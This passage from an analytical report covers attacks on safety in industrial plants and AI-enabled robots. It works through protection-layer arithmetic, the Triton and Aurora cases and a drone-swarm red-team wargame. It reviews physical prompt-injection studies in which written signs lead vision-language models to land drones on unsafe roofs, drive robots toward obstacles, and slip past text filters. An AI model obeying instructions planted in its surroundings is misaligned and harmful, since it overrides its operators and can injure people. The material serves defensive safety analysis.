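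Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, attacked controllers that had learned to respect safety limits. They point out that earlier attacks mostly tried to lower a controller's performance, which might make a self-driving vehicle arrive late without making it crash. They instead trained their attacker on the safety rule in reverse. For a rule that a quantity must stay below a limit, the safety margin is

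margin = smallest value over time of (limit − quantity)

A reactor that peaks at 2,700 kPa under a limit of 3,000 kPa has a margin of 300 kPa, and a negative margin means it exceeded the limit. The attacker looks for false observations that make the margin negative. These attacks broke the safety rules more often than the earlier kind. The tests used simulated benchmarks, including robot tasks, but no industrial plant. The margin would still be useful for plant experiments to report alongside recall, since it measures how close a hidden attack came to doing damage.

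### Finding the second event with HAZOP

Process engineers have their own method for finding such events, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team of engineers and operators goes through the plant's drawings one section at a time, combining guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, level and pressure. Each combination that makes sense is a deviation, for which the team records the causes, consequences and existing safeguards. Part of the worksheet for the raw-water tank could look like this.

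| Deviation | Causes | Consequence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| More level | Inlet valve stuck open, outlet pump stopped, level sensor reads low | The tank overflows | Alarm and operator, automatic inlet shutdown |
| Less level | Outlet pump keeps running, level sensor reads high | The pump runs dry and the next stage loses its supply | Alarm and operator, automatic pump stop |
| Reverse flow | Pump stopped and a valve leaks | Water from the next stage enters the tank | Non-return valve |

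A misled detector can't be a cause here because it doesn't affect the level. It belongs in the last column as a safeguard that might fail. Teams usually consider one cause at a time and give credit for the safeguards listed beside it. This method suits equipment faults, such as a stuck valve, better than deliberate attacks.

Two extra questions adapt the worksheet to attacks. The first is whether somebody could bring about the cause on purpose, and the second is whether they could use the same access to disable the safeguards in that row. For "level sensor reads low", the safeguards may fail along with the sensor even without an attacker. If the alarm and the shutdown both use that sensor, one broken sensor causes the overflow and disables both safeguards.

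### Counting the layers of protection

HAZOP gives no frequencies, so engineers often follow it with layers of protection analysis (LOPA). They estimate how often an initiating event happens and multiply this by the probability that each protection layer fails when the plant needs it:

f = f₀ × p₁ × p₂ × …

Suppose the inlet valve sticks open once every ten years, so f₀ is 0.1 a year. The operators fail to respond to the alarm one time in ten (p₁ = 0.1), and the automatic shutdown system fails one time in 100 (p₂ = 0.01). Then the accident frequency f is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one accident every 10,000 years.

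As with the warehouse truck, multiplying averages works only if the steps are independent, and one attacker can break that assumption several times over.

| What the attacker controls | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | One accident in 10,000 years |
| The alarm | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 | One accident in 1,000 years, for as long as the alarm stays hidden |
| The alarm and the valve | 1 × 1 × 0.01 | A 1% chance of an accident per attack |
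| The alarm, the valve and the shutdown system | 1 × 1 × 1 | An accident in practically every attack |

An attacker who only hides the alarm and waits for a fault is unlikely to cause an accident. If the alarm stays hidden for a month, the chance of an accident in that time is 0.1 / 12 × 1 × 0.01, or about one in 12,000. An attack that also wears out the valve is more dangerous. If the valve then sticks once every two years, the accident frequency becomes 0.5 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year, or one accident in 200 years.

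In the last row, the original frequency no longer matters, because the attacker chooses when the event happens. If *a* is the number of such attacks a year, the total is roughly

F = f₀ × p₁ × p₂ + a

With one attack in 1,000 years, F is 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011, eleven times the original figure. A second networked shutdown system that also fails one time in 100 would cut the first term to 0.000001, but the total would still be about 0.001 if the attacker could disable both. A mechanical overflow pipe or relief valve with the same failure probability would reduce both terms, for a total of 0.000011, or one accident in about 90,000 years. Cary and Cebul point out that attackers can't reach such devices through the network.

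The value of *a* is a guess, as it was for the road patch and the insulin pump. But it has little effect on the comparison between the two kinds of layer unless attacks are far rarer than accidents.

Jamieson et al. (2023), in *HVA_CPS proposal*, use the term "hazardous vulnerability" for a combination of weaknesses that lets one attacker defeat both control and protection. In their example, a synchroniser matches an electricity generator to the grid before connecting it, and a protection relay disconnects it if the current gets too high. An intruder who reaches one engineering workstation through the company's network can change the settings of both devices, so that the generator connects out of step and the relay doesn't react in time. In the 2007 Aurora test, researchers repeatedly connected a 28-tonne generator to the grid out of step and destroyed it within a minute. A LOPA worksheet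 would list the synchroniser and the relay as separate layers unless somebody had noticed the shared workstation.

### From a changed setting to a broken compressor

Khan and Madnick (2020), in *Cybersafety Analysis of Industrial Control Systems*, traced a whole chain of this kind for a plant that supplies chilled water to buildings. They used a refinement of STPA-Sec, a method that starts from losses and looks for unsafe commands. The two losses they considered were physical damage to critical equipment and being unable to supply chilled water.

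A variable frequency drive sets the motor speed of each chiller's electric compressor. The machine resonates at certain critical speeds, so engineers program the drive to skip them. The drives in this plant accept changes to the list of critical speeds over the network.

| Link | In the chiller plant | Constraint that Khan and Madnick propose |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's action | Someone changes the critical speeds stored in the drive | Use drives that don't allow such changes over the network |
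| Unsafe control action | During start-up, the controller doesn't raise the speed past a critical value | – |
| Operator | The screen shows false values, or the operator doesn't know the critical speeds | An independent speed reading and a printed list of critical speeds |
| Physical state | The motor keeps turning at a speed where it resonates | Emergency shutdown when the two speed readings disagree |
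| Loss | Vibration damages the bearings and the motor shaft | – |

No component fails before the vibration starts, because the drive carries out its settings correctly. Khan and Madnick traced the weakness to a management decision to allow this type of drive. In other scenarios, a contractor brings in malware on a laptop or a memory stick during maintenance, or an intruder gets in through the internet link that a vendor uses to collect data. For that link, Khan and Madnick recommend hardware that can physically send data in only one direction.

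The most useful idea for a plant with learned monitoring is an independent speed reading, for which Khan and Madnick suggest a sensor on the shaft and a camera pointed at its display. If the drive reported a false speed, a detector that received the speed only through the drive would get the same false value as the operator's screen.

This trace does not involve machine learning. An outside energy service uses predictive analytics to recommend efficient operating points for the plant, but the attack doesn't pass through it. The analysis was done on paper, without a test on a compressor, and it follows the attack only as far as damage. Khan and Madnick left injury off the list of losses because they took the owner's point of view. An analyst concerned with people would have to add that loss and find out who works near the machine during start-up.

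### Triton and the safety system

The clearest real case of attackers reaching a safety system is Triton, the malware that MITRE gives as its example for Loss of Safety. In 2017 the attackers got into the network of an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia and tampered with its safety controllers, the computers that shut the process down when conditions become dangerous. Cary and Cebul report that an error in the malware put the safety system into its fail-safe state, which shut the plant down without lasting damage. Without that error, they write, the attackers could have physically damaged the plant. The same safety device was in use at 18,000 other sites, though the malware would have needed changes to work there.

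Triton did not involve machine learning either. It is relevant because the barrier that failed was a safety system, and disabling a safety system also causes no accident by itself. In the tank example, losing only the shutdown system gives an accident frequency of 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01 a year, or one accident in 100 years. To cause an accident, the attackers would still have had to wait for a dangerous state in the process or create one.

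A disabled shutdown system can also go unnoticed for a long time. Engineers find most hidden faults in such systems through regular tests. If a hidden fault occurs λ times a year and they test every T years, the system is out of action for half an interval on average after each fault, so

p₂ ≈ λ × T / 2

If the shutdown system develops one hidden fault in 50 years and is tested every year, its average probability of failing when needed is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, the figure used above. An attacker who disables the system the day after a test leaves the plant unprotected for almost a year, and malware might survive the test. A learned detector that watches process readings would probably not help, because changing the safety program does not affect flows or pressures until the plant needs the shutdown.

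### What standards and guidance require

IEC 61511 is the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. Under this standard, engineers carry out a hazard analysis, decide how much each layer of protection must reduce the risk, and give each automatic safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function may fail between one time in 10 and one time in 100 when the plant needs it, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The shutdown system in the example is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

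Engineers must also check whether the layers share causes of failure, and the second edition (2016) requires an assessment of the safety system's security weaknesses. A team that does both should identify the shared engineering workstation. The standard also limits the credit for the ordinary control system as a protection layer to a factor of ten. The team therefore can't claim a p₁ below 0.1 for a learned detector that runs on that system, however high its recall, and can't claim even 0.1 if the detector depends on the sensor whose failure starts the accident.

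Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, a four-step method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for critical infrastructure, assumes that a skilled attacker will get in.

1. Choose the few events that the organisation could not tolerate.
2. Map the equipment, software, people and suppliers that these events depend on.
3. Work out how an attacker would use them to cause each event.
4. Change the engineering so that the event can't happen, or limit its effects.

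The fourth step could mean fitting the chillers with drives whose critical speeds a technician can change only at the machine, and fitting the tank with an overflow pipe. Neither change depends on detecting the attacker, so a misled detector matters much less. The approach is expensive, though, and covers only the few events that the team picks at the start.

IEC 61511 has no specific rules on whether a trained model may carry a safety function. Its parent standard, IEC 61508, advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This isn't a general ban, and it predates today's neural networks. *Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report that ISO and IEC published in 2024, distinguishes AI that developers can assess with existing safety standards, AI that needs extra methods, and AI for which no adequate methods exist yet. A small, fixed model with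 few inputs might qualify for a modest safety function. A large network that monitors 82 sensors would be much harder to justify.

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published non-binding guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical processes. The agencies advise against letting AI such as large language models make safety decisions there, and say people should remain responsible for functional safety. They also recommend fail-safe arrangements for when the AI goes wrong, and sending data out of the plant without giving an outside AI service a way back in.

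Under these rules, learned monitoring can still give operators an extra warning, as long as nobody weakens another layer because of it. Suppose a plant's owners trust their new detector enough to test the shutdown system every two years instead of every year. The shutdown system's failure probability doubles to 0.02, and the accident frequency rises from one in 10,000 years to one in 5,000 years. If an attacker then hides the alarm, the frequency rises to one in 500 years.

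## A drone surveillance exercise that started from the losses

Khan and Madnick analysed their chiller plant without an opponent, so nobody tried to get around the constraints they proposed. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, adds an opponent in a wargame about a swarm of drones that guards the perimeter of a base. A defending team used STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose countermeasures, while an attacking team used a modified form of the same method to design attacks that would get past those countermeasures.

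### One operator and a swarm

One operator supervises the swarm through an agent, a program in which a language model plans the work and calls other software to carry it out. The operator gives the agent a general instruction, the agent turns it into mission commands, and a flight control system turns those into movements. A vision model searches the sensor data for people and objects, and the agent sends alerts and status reports to the operator. The operator therefore depends on the agent and the vision model to learn that something is wrong.

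Both teams followed the four steps of STPA-Sec, from losses to attack scenarios, but the attackers had no drawing of the system. They used a design method that Walsh and colleagues attribute to Poh to identify five responsibilities that any such system would have: making a mission plan, avoiding obstacles and other aircraft, turning the plan into actions, keeping the drone stable on its route, and recognising and remembering what to report. They then looked for unsafe control actions in each, preferred attacks that would work against many possible designs, and listed what they would need to find out by reconnaissance.

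All five responsibilities were in the defenders' design. This is only weak evidence that the attackers' method works, since almost any surveillance drone has to do these five things. But it suggests that keeping a design secret gives little protection against an attacker who reasons from the system's purpose.

### Four losses and a missing hazard

The teams separately listed the same four losses, in a different order.

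| Loss | Defenders' order | Attackers' order |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | 1 | 3 |
| Equipment or property | 2 | 4 |
| The mission, which is to defend the base | 3 | 2 |
| Sensitive information | 4 | 1 |

The order doesn't matter to a team that finishes its analysis, but a team that runs out of time has probably worked from the top. In that case, the defenders would have neglected the loss that the attackers ranked first. An attacker's order can also mislead an analyst who cares about injury. Someone who only wants a drone's recordings may bring it down to get them, and the falling drone can hit a person the attacker never thought about.

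The two lists of hazards also largely agreed, which Walsh and colleagues expected because hazards don't depend on how engineers build the system. The defenders' list was more detailed in places, such as listing false alarms and missed detections separately, while the attackers had one hazard for a drone that can't collect and report accurate data. The defenders missed one hazard that the attackers listed, a drone that becomes uncontrollable.

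STPA-Sec looks for unsafe commands hazard by hazard, and loss of control was not on the defending team's list, so nobody had a reason to ask which commands could leave a drone uncontrollable. They would still have found part of the problem, because an uncontrollable drone soon gets too close to the ground or to another aircraft, and both hazards were on their list. But the countermeasures differ, because keeping a safe distance takes sensors and steering, while an uncontrollable drone needs a way to come down safely without the agent or the radio link.

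### One missed alert and three attacks

Walsh and colleagues examine in detail one unsafe control action, in which the drone does not issue an alert when an unidentified person is present. The attackers had three ways to cause this.

| Attack | Defenders' countermeasure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders dress as the base's own forces, for whom the drone must not raise an alert | AprilTags, printed markers that a camera can read, to identify the base's own people | Fails |
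| Intruders wear an adversarial pattern that hides them from the vision model | The defenders considered training the model on such patterns and filtering the images | Open until someone tests it |
| Attackers create ambiguous signs of activity elsewhere, and the drone leaves its route to investigate | None | Succeeds |

The first outcome assumes that an intruder can't copy a guard's tag. An AprilTag is a printed pattern from a public set, and a camera can't tell an original from a copy. If an intruder can photograph a guard's tag and print it, the countermeasure fails and may even help the intruder, because the drone could mistake the intruder for a guard and stay silent. The base would have to change the tags often or check them against a list of who should be where.

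The teams declined to guess about the second attack, which seems right. The patterned T-shirt in the stop-sign study had to fool only a car's camera, but a drone looks down from a height at a changing angle. A test would also have to cover the whole time the intruder is in view, because if a single detection is enough for an alert, the pattern has to work throughout, as with the cars that remembered signs.

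The third attack works without fooling any model, because the drone is designed to investigate ambiguous signs. It resembles the chaff data attack in MITRE's ATLAS, but it wastes a drone's time instead of an analyst's and leaves part of the fence unwatched.

Some invented numbers show what a countermeasure would need to achieve. Suppose a drone passes each point of the fence every six minutes and an intruder needs eight minutes to cross the open ground behind it. The drone will always pass at least once during the crossing. If a decoy holds the drone up for four minutes, the gap grows to ten, and an intruder who sets off just after a pass gets across unseen. The barrier holds only if

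patrol interval + detour < crossing time

With these numbers, the designers would have to keep any detour under two minutes. They could also send a second drone to fill the gap, but another listed attack draws two drones away at once.

In all three scenarios, the trace stops at the missing alert. An intruder would still have to get past guards and reach somebody before anyone was hurt, and the exercise did not include an estimate of how likely that is.

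### What the defenders foresaw

The attackers proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The defenders had anticipated ten of the 21. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed.

The teams' lists overlapped less as the analysis went on. The defenders listed all four losses that the attackers had identified and all but one of the hazards, but fewer than half of the attacks. This is expected, because a few losses can be caused by very many different attacks. The result supports starting from losses to decide what a system must prevent, but it does not support treating the resulting list of attacks as complete.

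If the 21 attacks were a random sample of all possible attacks, the defenders' list would probably cover about 30% to 70% of all possible attacks. The sample was not random, because the attackers were trying to get past the defences. This favours attacks that the defenders had missed and makes coverage look too low. However, both teams used versions of the same method on the same system, so they may have missed some of the same attacks. Those attacks aren't counted, which would make coverage look too high.

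An attack that nobody foresaw can still fail. From the totals alone, anywhere from none to ten of the unforeseen attacks could have at least partly succeeded. The defenders were told to prefer countermeasures that work across many scenarios, and this is why that instruction matters more than the length of their list. For example, a way to bring a drone down without the radio link helps against jamming, a crashed agent and anything else that cuts the connection.

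The outcomes were largely judgements, and the teams did not fly most of the attacks. The decoy attack counted as a success because the defenders had no countermeasure, but nobody measured how long a drone would spend on a decoy or whether the operator would notice. DARPA (2025), the US defence research agency, stated in a presentation for its SABER programme that attacks on AI had "not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the participants had little experience from the field to judge by. Walsh and colleagues say one benefit of the exercise was that it showed which countermeasures need formal tests, and the adversarial pattern is a good example.

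They also conclude that STPA-Sec is an effective framework for attackers to target high-value losses. One exercise with one scenario can't establish that. It had no comparison team that started from ATLAS or the NIST taxonomy, so the result may owe as much to the people involved as to the method. Repeating it with several teams, some using only a catalogue, would be fairly cheap because it requires no drone flights.

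### The model or the system

Walsh and colleagues designed the exercise in response to earlier research on AI red teaming by Sinha (2025) at their institute. Sinha found that the red teaming of generative AI has two faults compared with red teaming in ordinary cybersecurity. Teams concentrate on attacking the model instead of the system around it, and they tend to make attacks more efficient without giving much thought to the real-world harm those attacks would cause.

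Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, report a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. In every AI paper, the team attacked an AI component, but none reported scanning the system for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. A system such as a self-driving car needs both kinds of testing, because an attacker will take the easiest route. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, separately and similarly criticize teams for looking for flaws in individual models and overlooking the system in which people use them.

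The figures describe published papers, which may differ from what companies do in private. A new attack on a model is easier to publish than an account of a badly configured server. The criticism also applies less to a chatbot, where the model's text can itself be the harm, than to a drone, where the text is only an early step toward harm.

Sinha and colleagues propose that AI red teaming should become a branch of cyber red teaming, which has established ways to define an adversary and agree on the limits of a test. They acknowledge the objection that AI differs so much from other software that the older structure would hold AI red teaming back, but reply that adversaries don't care about the distinction. They add that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components by adding suitable controls. This matters for adversarial patterns because a decade of research has made little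 progress in making models resist them.

Joining the two fields would do more to fix the first fault than the second. Cyber red teams say they mainly consider harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation. An analyst who wants the list of losses to include injuries still has to add them, as both teams in the drone exercise did.

The exercise widened the search beyond attacks on trained models. Only about a quarter of the attacks Walsh and colleagues name target one directly. The others include jamming the radio, draining the batteries, flooding the operator with alerts and striking when bad weather blinds the sensors. A tool such as SAMD, which builds scenarios from known software weaknesses, would have missed the decoy because that attack exploits no defect in the drone's software.

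### Misleading text in the surroundings

One attack on the list places written instructions where a drone's camera will see them. An agent that runs on a language model may read these instructions and treat them as orders, which the older object detectors in the stop-sign studies could not do.

This could happen in the exercise's system only if the words on a sign reach the agent, which they would if the vision model describes the scene in sentences or passes on the text it reads. They would not if the model reports only "person" and a position.

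Researchers have tested such attacks on several kinds of machine, most completely on a drone that had to make an emergency landing. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) simulated two neighbouring roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on the debris-covered roof labelling it safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs, even as its height, its angle and the light varied. The drone probably did worse than the car in the first stop-sign simulations because no tracker checked its choice against earlier frames and no pilot could overrule it.

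The simulated landing does not show harm, because the study recorded the choice of roof but not what the debris did to the drone. Only a separate test on still images included roofs with people on them. In that test, the sign led GPT-4o to choose the occupied roof in about 73% of cases, compared with none without it. The other model, InternVL, chose the occupied roof in 15.5% of cases even without a sign. A hazard analyst should list that error whether or not anyone would attack the drone.

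Burbano and colleagues also tested a small robot vehicle with another vehicle parked in front of it. They printed signs, photographed the scene from the robot's camera under different conditions, and recorded whether the model output an instruction to proceed. GPT-4o output that instruction in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the parked vehicle and 93% with a sign beside it. In one case, its written explanation included the risk of a collision, but it still recommended moving on because the sign suggested it was safe. Training the model to see obstacles better would not have helped in that case, because it had already detected the danger.

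Other studies cover different parts of the chain.

| Study | Machine | What carries the false text | Last step measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues | Simulated drone | A sign on a roof | The landing |
| Burbano and colleagues | Robot vehicle | A printed sign, photographed | The model's command |
| Dorzhiev | Simulated wheeled robot | Text in an image | The speed command sent to the wheels |
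| Ling and colleagues | Camera-equipped ground vehicle | Text on a bag, book, screen or poster | A target word in the model's answer |
| *If you're waiting for a sign...* | Driving and drone-landing models | Edited pictures | The action that the model chose |

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, assumed an attacker who doesn't know what the user has asked. In their tests on the ground vehicle, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on each of six models. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's chosen word appeared in the model's answer, which is further from an accident than a wrong turn. The success rate against GPT-4o fell from 93% at one metre to 36% at five, and from 93% for text seen head-on to 12% at an angle of 60 degrees. Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to changes in viewpoint,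 but the success rate at 60 degrees, the widest angle, doesn't support that.

A slow robot that drives straight at the text will come within a metre of it, so the higher rates apply. Text that works only from a few metres away takes effect too late to stop a car at 30 mph from braking for a pedestrian. The stop-sign patterns that worked only close up had the same limitation. Larger lettering would work from farther away.

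Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, traced the text through every piece of software between the image and the motors. The robot's task was to drive to one zone, and the text told it to drive to another. Across five language models and three wordings, with 100 runs for each combination, the attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100%. Success did not rise or fall steadily with model size. One model with 70 billion parameters and one with about four billion followed all three wordings every time, while two models of intermediate size resisted one wording completely and followed the other two.

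Dorzhiev also built a filter that blocked every known wording. When it was tested against 19 disguised wordings, text got through in 10.2% of 570 trials. That average is misleading, because two of the wordings got through in 58 of their 60 trials and the other 17 never did. An attacker who can try the wordings beforehand will use one of those two, just as an attacker could choose either of the two sign patterns that fooled the car every time.

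An experiment can also leave out the first steps of an attack. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studies teams of robots and inserts the false text directly into the language model's input. Its success rates are an upper bound, as the study acknowledges, because a real camera would misread some words. Newer models have since replaced those in Burbano's and Ling's tests, so the rates from those tests also need measuring again before anyone uses them in a hazard analysis.

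Ignoring all text would stop these attacks, but the model would also miss genuine signs. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a driving model told to go straight turned right because of text in an advertisement. The same unprotected model drove on when shown a genuine "Road Closed" sign, an error that ignoring all text would guarantee. Ling and colleagues found the same conflict when they masked text in the camera image. Masking all of it worked best but removed useful signs, while masking only suspicious words let attacks through.

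The paper with the "Road Closed" example proposes a check that compares the text with the rest of the scene. In its drone-landing case, the check noticed people on the roof that the text recommended and chose another roof. This check still depends on the same camera image that contains the text. A separate range sensor could detect debris or people on a roof without reading anything, but it would need to be able to block the landing itself. An experiment with Dorzhiev's robot shows why. The robot's software turned laser scanner readings into a written description and gave that to the language model. When an attacker with access to the robot's internal network supplied false readings, the robot made the wrong movement in every run.
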